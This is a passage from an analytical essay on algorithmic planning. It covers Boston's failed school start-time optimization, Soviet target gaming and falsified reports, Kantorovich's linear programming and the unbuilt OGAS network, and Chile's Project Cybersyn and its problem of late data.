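| Timetable | Teenagers starting before 8:00 | Students whose time changes | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
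|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 600 | 0 | 480 | 300 |
| Swap | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 500 |

The program recommends the timetable with the lower total. With a weight of 0.8 on teenagers' starts, it recommends the swap, and with equal weights it recommends keeping the present times. The recommendation changes at a weight of 0.625. Both recommendations are correct for their weights, and the district can't determine which weights to use from facts about the buses or the schools.

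Leaving out a goal matters as much as weighting one badly. The swap makes 400 young children start at 7:30, but neither goal includes them. If the district counts them at 0.8 each, like the teenagers, the total for the swap under the first set of weights rises from 200 to 520, which makes keeping the old times, at 480, the better option.

### The goals Boston chose

In the fall of 2016 the district asked parents and staff to score every quarter-hour start time from 7:00 to 9:30. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but people disagreed widely, even within a single school. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students.

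Officials therefore gave up on satisfying individual preferences and adopted broader goals. They wanted more high school students to start after 8:00 and fewer elementary students to finish after 4:00. They also wanted to give priority to schools with many special education students, to move money from buses to classrooms, and to do all of this equitably. Goodman writes that they told the School Committee these aims had taken precedence over "minimizing overall change in the system".

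Leaving out the goal of limiting change effectively gave it a weight of zero. The software could have handled it, since the team's technical appendix lists it first among the possible goals, with a penalty that could grow with the size of the shift. The main goals also didn't penalize very early starts for young children. The only one that concerned elementary hours was to let students out before 4:00, so an elementary school that opened at 7:15 scored perfectly on it.

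The School Committee unanimously approved the policy, a set of criteria for choosing start times, on December 6, 2017. Families saw how the criteria affected their own school only after the vote, when the district announced the times. Superintendent Tommy Chang said he was confident that most families would be better off (WHDH, *Boston Public Schools announce new start time*, 2017).

The timetable did very well on the goals set for it. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 a.m. would fall from 74 percent to 6, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 p.m. from 33 percent to 15. The team expected savings of up to $18 million. But 105 of the 125 schools would have new times, WBUR (2017) reported, and some elementary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Seventeen elementary schools faced a change of two hours or more, according to figures from City Council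 President Michelle Wu's office, published in Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

More than 80 people signed up to complain at the next committee meeting. WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017) reports that one mother, Susan Lombardi-Verticelli, said officials had asked parents what they wanted and then "went ahead with what you wanted". Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, asked who would pay for after-school care that she already couldn't afford. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. Wu said no school should move by more than an hour in one year and threatened to vote against the schools' budget.

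The team could have built Wu's limit into the software by removing every start time more than an hour from a school's current one. This would probably have required more buses or made more teenagers start early, because adding a restriction can't improve the best possible total. But the district had already announced its timetable. Chang withdrew it on December 22, writing in a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Families knew which officials to blame and got an answer in about two weeks, much faster than people with wrongful automated debts in Australia would.

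### Was the old timetable any fairer?

The plan's defenders had a strong case against the existing timetable. A 1990 policy had sorted schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and required the groups to rotate every five years. The district never rotated them, so most schools still had their 1990 start times. By 2017 elementary schools in wealthier neighborhoods started later, and disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Chang told the committee meeting that 10 percent of white elementary students started before 8:00, compared with 31 percent of Black and 27 percent of Latino students. Keeping the timetable also assigned early starts to some students, but no official had to defend that choice.

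Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, had signed an op-ed criticizing how the city set the algorithm's priorities, but after meeting the researchers he came to think the new schedule was better on the whole. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* describes a photograph of the protesters that the researchers showed him. Nearly all of the protesters were white, in a school system where white families made up about 15 percent. Ito suspects that families who stood to gain paid less attention, which is a good reason not to treat the protest as the view of the whole city. The teachers' union welcomed the schedule's withdrawal but also said it would be hard news for families who had looked forward to later high school starts.

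But civil rights groups opposed the plan too. In the *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights supported later high school starts but said that no research supported a 7:15 start for the youngest children. They argued that parents of color more often had low-wage jobs with little flexibility. The same change in hours can therefore be harder on a poorer family, which may have to pay for afternoon care or give up work.

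The district's figures support both sides. Under the plan, just under half of elementary students in every racial group would have started before 8:00, which was far more equal than the old timetable but worse for every group. QUEST, a parents' group, asks in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* whether a plan that spreads hardship evenly is a good plan. Goodman's figures are more favorable to the plan. About 54 percent of each group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39 percent of white students, the best-placed group, under the old timetable. Her figures appear to cover students of all ages, including the teenagers who gained.

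The team's formula for fairness has the same weakness. It takes the average penalty for each of two groups of schools and squares the difference. If half the children in each group start early, the result is zero. If 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other do, the result is positive, so the timetable counts as less fair even though fewer children in each group start early. It isn't clear how far Boston used this formula. Chang said race was not a factor in the scheduling, whereas Goodman writes that the model optimized for equity between white and minority students.

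### Why the bus routes survived

The new bus routes disrupted families much less than the new start times would have. Students' average walk and ride stayed the same, and most of the gain came from using buses better. The start times would have changed the working day for parents at 84 percent of schools.

People also agreed that routing should make buses fuller, within its limits. But people who supported every goal on the district's list for start times could still disagree about how much weight to give teenagers' sleep relative to six-year-olds' sleep.

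Bus routes are also easier to undo than school start times. A district can put a bus back next month, and Boston kept some spare capacity by removing 50 buses when its software had calculated that it could remove 120. A family that has changed jobs or arranged new childcare can't switch back so easily, even if the school returns to its old hours.

The amount of consultation doesn't explain the difference. The district's process reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff and included 17 community meetings, according to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the second part of Goodman's essay in The Regulatory Review. The district asked people about their values and preferred times but gave them no chance to try the model or see how a set of priorities would affect their school. This mattered little for routes, but it meant that most people's first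 real information about start times was the finished result.

Routing isn't always safe, though. In 2023 the school district in Louisville, Kentucky, used a company's software to cut its bus routes from 730 to 600. Boston's software had found a cut of about the same proportion, but Boston had not tried to make it in one year. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes the "transportation disaster" that followed in Louisville and suggests the size of the cut was more likely the cause than AI. Some students had to walk a long way to their stops before dawn. Aaron Schecter, a researcher who studies trust in automation, told Fortune (2023) that such a plan might be "algorithmically correct" but that parents wouldn't want it.

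### Who may choose the weights

To use an optimizer, officials have to quantify choices that they used to leave vague. The MIT team's curve of cost against satisfaction let the district measure a trade-off in its start times for the first time. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reports that few parents had realized that later start times for high schools would mean earlier ones for elementary schools. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, told the Globe that the work was worth doing even though the plan failed, because exposing disparities is better than "continuing in ignorance". He's right that the old timetable had avoided criticism because nobody looked at it closely.

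Publishing the weights would still not have given officials the right to impose them. Bertsimas and colleagues hoped leaders could use "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" in place of the whims of special interests, but Boston's community had at most agreed on a list of goals. How much each goal counted was a political decision, and a family that would lose two hours of its morning could understand the formula and still reject it. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues more broadly, using San Francisco's system for assigning students to schools, that collecting and combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control, since people may object to the options themselves. Boston's survey let parents rate start times, but not decide whether saving money should be a goal.

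Goodman wants people to have a chance to test a model before officials settle on a plan, and to have some recourse afterward. Boston's contest required neither. Nine months after the plan was withdrawn, the Globe published a simulation that let readers vary the priorities.

Delarue and Martin changed their approach when they worked with Zhen Lian of Yale on San Francisco's schools. They gave officials a spreadsheet for ticking constraints and comparing thousands of good-enough schedules, instead of presenting one best timetable. Delarue told UVA Darden, his business school, that each new run took tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. The district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved over $5 million a year, according to the team's paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Most of the elementary school parents and staff who answered a survey a year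 later approved.

That is encouraging, particularly because elementary families had led the revolt in Boston. But San Francisco also had a state law requiring later starts, and it made the change while students were returning from a year of online classes. The tools may have helped a good deal, but we can't tell how much from one city with those advantages.

In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) replace the spreadsheet with a chatbot. Language models played principals, parents and officials who wanted different things from a ten-school timetable. The chatbot found the simulated person's best timetable 65 percent of the time through conversation, compared with 17 percent after a single exchange. This is good evidence that goals are hard to write down in one go, at least for simulated people. But each conversation served one person with one set of preferences,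 whereas Boston had to choose between the parents of teenagers and the parents of six-year-olds.

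## Targets and false reports in Soviet economic planning

Soviet factory managers had a lot to gain by misleading the planners, because the reports that planners used to steer the economy also decided the managers' pay. Boston's schools had little to gain by giving the scheduling software false figures about their students. Managers who face harder targets have more reason to send in false figures, whereas the sensor on the water tank doesn't stick more often when the council raises its goals.

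The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set the priorities of the Soviet economy. Planners turned these priorities into production quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. From the late 1950s, Soviet mathematicians and engineers argued that computers could do this work far better. Their mathematics was sound, but it needed accurate figures and an agreed goal, which the planning system did not provide.

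### Why managers held back

The best evidence on how managers behaved comes from Soviet court and party files that stayed secret until the 1990s. In *Forging Success* (2010), Mark Harrison uses them to study 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 cases of false reporting that party investigators confirmed between 1943 and 1962.

Managers' overriding aim was to fulfill the plan. If a month's output fell one percent short, the factory director lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, and in some cases far more. His deputies lost money too. A manager at 99 percent therefore had a strong reason to reach 100 by whatever means he could.

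*Target gaming* is meeting a measured target in a way that defeats its purpose. According to Harrison, Soviet quotas in industry, construction and transport were usually in rubles at fixed prices, and only those for food and timber were in weight or volume. Popular accounts instead describe factories that made everything too heavy or too long because their output was counted in tons or meters. Targets in any of these units can be gamed, because a factory can meet them by making heavier or longer goods, or goods with high prices on the planners' list, whether or not the buyer can use them.

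Planners also tended to base next year's target on this year's result, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 machines and could make 110. If it makes 110, its next target may be 110, and one late delivery of steel will then cost the director his bonus. If he stops at 101, he collects this year's bonus and keeps the capacity to make nine more in a bad year, while the planners think 101 is the most the factory can make.

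Managers therefore hid reserves. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan in 1952 with equipment that the planners didn't know it had. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew cotton on undeclared land in 1958, so its yield per acre looked excellent. Few such cases reached investigators, and Harrison suggests this was because hiding reserves usually worked. Investigators learned of the cases he found only when an insider reported the manager for something else, such as corruption or nepotism.

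It was partly sensible for factories to hide capacity, because supplies often failed to arrive and planners could raise a quota without warning. A factory with nothing in reserve was fragile. But the planners couldn't move a spare machine to a factory that needed it if they didn't know the machine existed.

### Padded reports

A manager with no reserves could still report goods he hadn't made. Russians called these additions *pripiski*. They were a crime under Soviet law, and a customer who didn't receive the goods would notice at once, so the manager usually needed help.

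In August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, told Moscow that it had fulfilled its monthly plan, but it didn't finish the August tanks until September 15. At the end of September, 44 percent of that month's plan was still unfinished. The provincial party secretary knew and told the director to make up the difference by October 5. On October 2 the factory reported that it had completed 100.3 percent of the September plan, and it finished the work on October 15. Between those two dates, it won third prize in a national competition for factories. The fraud probably came out because the workers, who knew how many tanks they had built, began to grumble about the prize.

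The army did eventually get those tanks, but the potatoes sold by farms in Ovruch, a rural district in Ukraine, were never delivered. In November 1960 the farms were short of their quota, and local officials gave them receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms would supposedly store until spring. The state purchasing office paid 340 rubles a ton. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The books of both the farms and the purchasing office agreed, showing that the farms had met their quota and that the office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned profit. The farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and workers in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

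Officials could also count real goods twice. In 1958, officials in another district sent farm workers to buy butter and other dairy products from shops in Moscow and Leningrad, then delivered the products to the state as new production.

False reporting went furthest in Ryazan, a province southeast of Moscow. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to match American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Ryazan's party chief, Aleksei Larionov, made huge promises, and other regions copied them. Reported deliveries soared at first because farms slaughtered their breeding animals, provinces bought meat from one another and counted it again, and officials included deliveries they expected to make later. But the provinces couldn't all keep their promises by buying from their neighbors. The scheme collapsed in a public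 scandal in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

Chelyabinsk's housing program is the case closest to a modern city's problems. In 1957, Khrushchev had promised to end the urban housing shortage within 10 to 12 years. In the last days of 1960, the city's leaders accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks with 50,000 square meters of floor space. The blocks lacked plaster, plumbing, heating and floors, and some had no roofs. Repairs to apartments added in the previous two years had already cost 27 million rubles. City officials had collected large bonuses based on such reports. In 1959 they illegally reduced their own construction plan, failed to complete the smaller plan properly, and shared a million rubles in bonuses for completing it.

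The provincial party defended the people responsible, but the residents exposed them, because a family living in an apartment can see that it has no roof.

### How common was it?

Alec Nove, a British economist who studied the Soviet Union, thought false reports did less harm to the statistics than one might expect. In 1956 he proposed what became known as the law of equal cheating. If managers exaggerate by the same proportion every year, reported output is too high, but its growth rate is correct. If true output goes from 100 to 110 and every report is 10 percent too high, the reports show 110 and 121, and growth is still 10 percent. But if the exaggeration rises from 5 to 15 percent, the reports show 105 and 126.5, which is growth of about 20 percent.

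Other economists objected that managers would cheat more when targets were harder, and Harrison's files support them. The cases cluster in the war, in Stalin's last full year in power and around 1960, when Khrushchev was demanding meat and housing. The evidence is thin, because there were fewer than five confirmed cases a year on average. But Harrison gives a good reason to doubt that the peaks came from inspectors looking harder. Closer inspection should have turned up more small frauds, and the frauds were larger in the years when there were more of them.

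We don't know how many reports were false. Émigrés told Western researchers that small exaggerations were normal and large ones dangerous. The average fraud in the party's files covered 22 percent of the plan, so investigators probably saw only the worst cases. Many trials had one or two defendants and a few had six or more, but only six trials had three to five. Harrison infers that groups of three to five were the best at avoiding detection, because they had enough people to confirm one another's stories but few enough that no one would defect. The sample is small, though, and the pattern could have other explanations.

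### Kantorovich's method

In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, published a method for finding the best use of limited resources. Mathematicians now call it *linear programming*.

Suppose a workshop makes doors and window frames. A door takes 4 boards and 2 hours of machine time, and a frame takes 2 boards and 3 hours. The workshop has 200 boards and 180 hours. Planners value a door at 3 points and a frame at 2. If the workshop makes *d* doors and *f* frames, the problem is to make 3*d* + 2*f* as large as possible while

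4*d* + 2*f* ≤ 200 (boards)

2*d* + 3*f* ≤ 180 (hours)

If the workshop makes only doors, it runs out of boards after 50 doors, worth 150 points. If it makes only frames, it runs out of hours after 60 frames, worth 120 points. The best plan is to make 30 doors and 40 frames, which uses up all the boards and hours and is worth 170 points.

The method also shows how much one more unit of each resource would add to the total, an amount now usually called the resource's *shadow price*. With 8 more boards, the best plan becomes 33 doors and 38 frames, worth 175 points, up from 170. The 8 boards add 5 points, so each board has a shadow price of 0.625 points. The same calculation gives an hour of machine time a shadow price of 0.25 points. At those prices, the workshop's original boards and hours are together worth 200 × 0.625 + 180 × 0.25 = 170 points, the same as the original plan.

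A planner can use these prices to decide where to send materials and which products to make. If another workshop could get a full point from each extra board, some of the boards should go there. If a proposed shutter takes 1 board and 2 hours, it uses 1.125 points' worth of resources and is worth making only if planners value it at more than that. Some of Kantorovich's followers hoped that the state could publish such prices and let factories trade with one another, instead of sending each one detailed orders.

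The method assumes somebody has chosen the right values. If a door counts for 5 points instead of 3, the best plan is 50 doors and no frames, and the builders get houses without windows. Kantorovich often avoided choosing values by fixing the proportions of the output, such as three frames for every door, and producing as many sets as possible. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) points out that someone must then choose the proportions, which is the same decision in another form. Boston's school officials faced this decision when they chose their weights.

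It also assumes that the data are true. If the manager reports 160 boards and hides 40, the computer correctly calculates the best plan for 160 boards, which is 15 doors and 50 frames, worth 145 points. The manager gets an easier target and a secret stock for emergencies, but the economy loses 25 points. Even honest figures take a lot of preparation. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog essay about this period, repeats a researcher's complaint that he spent 90 percent of his time cleaning data and 10 percent modeling.

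### The network that the Soviet Union didn't build

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialized in military computing, proposed a national network of computer centers. The centers would solve military problems in wartime and economic ones in peacetime, when the army needed them less. The army refused to share its facilities with civilians, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.

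Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kyiv, had a larger plan, the All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. The plan called for three levels: a computing center in Moscow, up to 200 centers in other cities, and up to 20,000 local sites at factories and other enterprises. Authorized users anywhere on the network would be able to enter and read data. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) puts the cost at 20 billion rubles over 30 years and the staff needed to run the system at 300,000. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash.

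Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo on October 1, 1970, at a meeting that opens CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay by the historian Benjamin Peters. The two most powerful men in the country, Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, were absent, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, pushed through a counterproposal that allowed factories to install computers but provided no money to connect them.

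Accounts differ on what the party congress of 1971 then decided. According to the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor, the congress approved the idea of OGAS. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, it endorsed only local systems. The congress may have praised the network without funding it, since the country got only the local systems.

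By the end of 1985, about 3,700 of roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had computer systems for management. Most used them for bookkeeping, and few had a direct connection to a ministry. In its study, the CIA projected that Soviet spending on computing in the economy would total 24.5 billion rubles for 1966–1985. That is more than Reynolds's figure for OGAS, although the two sums cover different things. The government was willing to buy computers in large numbers, so expense can't fully explain why it didn't link them.

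### Who opposed it

Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science, emphasizes the politics of a shared network, which would have changed who had information and therefore who could make decisions. He describes resistance at every level of the bureaucracy, which used endless reviews and revisions to slow the reform until it stopped. The reformers couldn't bypass these officials, because the reform was meant to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined" ("InterNyet," 2008, quoted in *A lost cyber utopia*, 2020).

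Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, puts more weight on rivalry between institutions. The Soviet state looks like a single pyramid on paper, but its ministries competed for money and influence with few rules to restrain them. The statistics office and Gosplan, the state planning agency, both wanted to control the network. Gerovitch's essay in Baltic Worlds describes what happened when economists asked the Defense Ministry to share its own network. The ministry replied that it got all the money it wanted and the economists got none: "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." (Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) gives the exchange in full.)

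These explanations are compatible, and the factory managers' incentives add to them. The network needed the cooperation of the managers, who were also the people padding the reports. The CIA study found that managers had little reason to want a computer, because installing one disrupted production and put the month's target at risk, and a working system threatened their ability to control and manipulate information.

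But politics may not fully explain the failure of OGAS. Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* doubts that Soviet institutional culture was the main reason, and even a united government would have struggled to build the network with the computers available. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine computers. The Moscow institute that was supposed to design the economic network received its first computer in 1967, a slow machine that it had to install in a local high school.

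If the network had succeeded, it could have caught some frauds by comparing records. Factory no. 255 got away with its false August tank report only because nobody in Moscow compared it with the army's deliveries. But someone would still have had to look in the warehouse to catch the potato fraud, because the farms and the purchasing office had agreed on the lie and money had changed hands, so their records would have matched.

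### Would a stronger computer have been enough?

Economists had argued about central planning long before OGAS. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case against it in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this week or which supplier can deliver by Friday. People on the spot know these things but seldom write them down. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize without anyone telling them why. A planner would have to gather all that knowledge before acting on it.

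Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, replied in the 1990s that modern computers had weakened this argument. Businesses already record most of their stocks and orders electronically and can send the records anywhere. The calculation is also manageable because each product directly uses only a small fraction of the others. With 10 million products and 100 direct inputs each, one pass through the list to work out what each product requires takes a billion multiplications. An ordinary computer can do this easily, and a few dozen passes give a good approximation. Cockshott and Cottrell proposed letting consumers buy what they liked and using the sales to decide what to make more of.

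This shows that a computer can balance a plan, which means working out the steel, coal and labor needed for a chosen list of goods. Finding the best plan is harder because the computer must also compare different lists and different ways of making each item. Shalizi estimates that the number of steps in the standard methods grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to choose. A thousand times as many quantities therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

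Nove reported that the Soviet Union made 12 million different products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes a computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat coats in the two cities as separate goods. With just 1,000 locations, the plan must set 12 billion quantities, and the calculation would take the same computer about 1,000 years. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time. Calculating only the prices is no quicker, which is a problem for Kantorovich's followers.

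The argument about computing limits is the part of the case against planning most likely to weaken with time, so it would be unwise to rest the case on it. Shalizi was writing in 2012, and his formula is an upper limit for any problem of this type. Real economies may have structure that faster methods can use, though Shalizi doubts this will help much because nearly everything competes for the same labor.

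Shalizi's point about the goal holds however fast the computers are. A company can compare plans by their profit, but a country has no such measure and must decide how millions of goods trade off against each other, such as how many diapers are worth one towel. Voters could choose between short summaries of competing plans, but officials would have to fill in the details, which also involve values. A dictator would know no better than anyone else how many brown shoes the country needs. Shalizi concludes that planning works within limited areas if the planners can get good data. A city's water supply is one such area, but the city doesn't run it for profit, so it still has to decide what it wants the system to achieve.

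Current AI helps more with Hayek's problem than with managers' lies. It can read invoices, maintenance notes and photographs that no planner in 1970 could have used, and it can compare a factory's reports with its electricity bill, which would have caught the cruder frauds. Hidden capacity is harder to find. If a factory that could make 110 machines has made 101 every year, all its records will truthfully show 101, and so will a forecast based on them.

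Bonuses can give managers a reason to report honestly, so Shalizi slightly overstates the problem when he writes that mathematics has no good way to deal with people who lie to planners. In the 1970s, Soviet planners experimented with bonuses that rewarded managers for choosing an accurate target themselves. Suppose a manager gets 2 rubles for each machine in the target he chooses, plus 1 ruble for each machine he makes above it, but loses 3 rubles for each machine he falls short. If he expects to make 110 machines, he does best by telling the truth, because a target of 110 earns him 220 rubles while a target of 100 or 120 earns 210. The scheme requires an honest count of the machines, and it fails if planners use his answer to set harsher terms the next year, because he then has a reason to hide capacity again.

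### When a city's contractors supply the data

False reports also occur outside communist economies. Harrison (2016) observes in *Pripiski* that accounting fraud occurs wherever owners leave others to manage their property and rely on them to report the results. A city that pays a contractor to run its buses or repair its roads is in the same position as those owners, and so is a council that judges its own departments by figures the departments compile.

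An AI operator can make this worse. A city might pay a contractor to repair potholes within five days of a complaint and let an AI operator schedule the crews. A proper repair takes 40 minutes, so a crew can do 12 in an eight-hour shift. When crews fall behind, they fill some holes with a 20-minute patch and record them as repaired. If half the repairs are patches, the recorded average is 30 minutes, and the AI starts to assign 16 jobs a shift. Crews can't do 16 proper repairs in a shift, so they patch more holes, and the average falls again. The roads get worse while the performance figures improve. This is the ratchet effect, even though no planner intended it.

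The city could break the cycle by having someone other than the contractor inspect a few randomly chosen repairs a month later. It would learn more from those inspections than from the contractor's complete records. The inspector must not gain from a good result. In Chelyabinsk, the officials who accepted the roofless apartments were paid for them. Comparing the contractor's records with those of the department that hired it is a weaker check if that department also has a target for potholes. In Ovruch, the books of the farms and the purchasing office matched because both had targets to meet.

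Residents can help check repairs because they know whether the hole outside their house is still there. The city should keep their complaints separate from the contractor's records and not let the contractor close them. It also needs to protect employees who expose false entries. Soviet leaders praised such people in principle but usually failed to protect them when their bosses retaliated, which helped the padding of reports continue for decades.

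The contractor's records are still useful, especially for planning. They are likely to be more accurate if the city doesn't also use them to decide how much to pay the contractor. A crew that loses nothing by writing down 40 minutes has no reason to write 20, and the software can then assign that crew 12 potholes a day.

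## Late data and a bypassed safeguard: Chile's Project Cybersyn

In 1972, two years after the Soviet Politburo declined to pay for OGAS, a national computer network, Chile began linking its state-run factories to a computing office in Santiago. The system, Project Cybersyn, was much smaller than OGAS. It used a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over long distances, and time on one mainframe computer. Its designers wanted to warn factory managers of trouble early and to keep the government out of problems that a factory could solve itself. But the warnings came too late to be much use, and the staff who sent them skipped the step that protected factories from government interference.

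Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970, and by the end of 1971 his government had taken over more than 150 companies. CORFO, the state development corporation, had to run them but had no experience of doing so. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer near the top of CORFO, asked Stafford Beer, a British consultant, for help. Beer applied *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to companies. In an extract from *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, the historian Eden Medina (2012), who interviewed many of the participants, writes that Allende told Beer the system must be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic".

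### Four parts, one computer

The telex network, Cybernet, was the most useful part of Cybersyn. The state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed, as Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn*, so the team could start without importing any. Companies sent their figures only once a day, although Beer's early reports described real-time control. The team sometimes won over factory managers by offering them a free telex machine, and some private factory owners asked to join to get one. These details come from Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), the Spanish version of a 2006 article.

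Cyberstride, the statistical software, searched the figures for signs of trouble. Consultants in London wrote a preliminary version, which produced its first results in March 1972, four months after Beer arrived. Chilean engineers then visited the factories, chose about five indicators for each and set acceptable ranges for them. One indicator was the share of workers who were absent, which Beer used as a measure of social unease. By May 1973 the project covered about a quarter of the nationalized industries, more than a hundred in all.

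CHECO, an economic simulator, would have let officials test a policy on a model of the economy before adopting it. The team tried it on national statistics and got disappointing results, which Beer's group blamed on delays in the data. The simulator stayed experimental. Shalizi, in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), found no mention in Medina's book of any decision-maker consulting it.

The operations room made the project famous because photographs of it look like a science-fiction film. Officials were meant to sit in seven fiberglass chairs, press buttons in the armrests to bring up data, and discuss problems that lower levels of management had failed to solve, but the room remained a prototype. Its screens displayed slides, and graphic designers had to draw every chart by hand. Medina recounts in *How to Manage a National Economy* that when Allende tried the buttons at the end of December 1972,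 the wrong slides appeared because the summer heat had upset the electronics.

### Telling a bad day from a decline

Cyberstride used a forecasting method, published by P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens in 1971, to work out what kind of change an unusual figure represented. A low reading might be noise or a passing fault, in which case the next one should be normal. It might be a *step*, a lasting drop to a new level. Or it might be the start of a *trend*, in which case the next reading should be lower still.

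Suppose a textile mill reports its daily output as a percentage of what it could produce: 76, 83, 80, 76, 85 and then 70. The first five readings average 80 and have a standard deviation, a measure of their usual spread, of about 4. A reading as far from the average as 70 would occur by chance on about one day in 80. That is unusual enough to notice, but the cause may be only a power cut.

The program gives each explanation a probability. In this example, a passing dip is the most likely, based on past experience. The next day's reading is 71, and the program scores how well each explanation predicted it, where 1 is a perfect match.

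| Explanation | Probability after the reading of 70 | Predicted next reading | Match with 71 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing dip | 60% | 80 | 0.08 | 14% |
| Step | 30% | 70 | 0.97 | 85% |
| Trend | 10% | 60 | 0.02 | 1% |

The program calculates the last column by multiplying each old probability by its match and scaling the results to add up to 100 percent. A lasting drop is now by far the most likely explanation. The full method also updates its estimates of the normal level and slope as readings arrive. Cyberstride could distinguish a steady trend from an accelerating one.

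If an indicator had moved outside its acceptable range, staff at ECOM, the national computing company, sent an alert by telex. Beer called this an *algedonic* signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. The people who received it knew that something was wrong at the mill, but they still had to find the cause and respond, for example by looking for another supplier of thread.

The calculation needs a second reading to distinguish a temporary dip from a lasting change, so daily readings add a day's delay even if messages travel instantly. Suppose output falls by 10 points a day, to 70 on Monday and 60 on Tuesday. The program can detect the trend from Tuesday's figure, but if the results take three days to come back, the manager receives the alert on Friday, when output has already fallen to 30.

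### Why better statistics could not make up for the delay

Delays of this length were normal. The team first used ECOM's best mainframe, then moved to a less busy one when the wait for processing passed 48 hours. Raul Espejo, the project's operations director, recalls that data and reports arrived with "few days of delay", which the team called "almost real time" (Espejo, 2022, *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*).

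Timeliness is part of data quality because an accurate figure can arrive too late for the decision that depends on it. For example, the town's water tank holds 1,000 cubic meters when filled to 5 meters. The town draws 100 cubic meters an hour, so with the pump off, a full tank empties in ten hours. Suppose readings reach the controller a day late. A reading of 5 meters then means the tank was full yesterday. If the pump has been off since then, the taps have been dry for 14 hours.

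Averaging the readings or fitting a trend to them won't help, because the tank has emptied since the last reading. The town could instead run the pump on a timetable based on usual water use. That would work on most days, but the readings would no longer control the pump. If a water main burst, staff would hear about it from residents long before they saw it in the data.

The faster a process changes, the fresher the data must be. Day-old readings are good enough for a reservoir that takes three months to empty. Cybersyn's figures were a great improvement on Chile's earlier economic statistics, which took six months to collect. From late 1972, CORFO used figures a few days old to compile a daily report on production and transport for the presidential palace. Those figures were recent enough for a minister deciding which industry needed help next month, but too old for a factory manager with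 a failing boiler.

That manager had to spend staff time collecting and sending figures, and in return he got an alert about a boiler problem he had seen himself days earlier. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that reminding managers to send their data was very frustrating. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) reports that neither he nor Espejo could force managers to take part.

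Shalizi thinks the delay discouraged busy managers from reporting promptly. This would have made the problem worse, because late reports delayed the alerts further and gave managers even less reason to report. Chilean managers gained little from reporting, unlike Soviet managers, who falsified reports because their bonuses depended on them. Shalizi adds that the Chilean managers might also have begun to slant their figures if Cybersyn had become important.

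### What the telex network did in the October strike

In October 1972, 40,000 truck owners stopped work and blocked roads to protest against the government. Business associations joined them, and food, fuel and raw materials ran short. Flores set up a command center in the presidential palace and others for transport, industry, energy and the supply of goods, and linked them by telex. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day.

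If a factory was running out of fuel, its *interventor*, or government-appointed manager, could telex the committee for his industry, which then asked other factories to send some. Officials also used the telex network to find free trucks and open roads. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, said that it let the government coordinate the 200 trucks whose drivers were still loyal to it. He also valued having a written record, which a telephone call doesn't leave.

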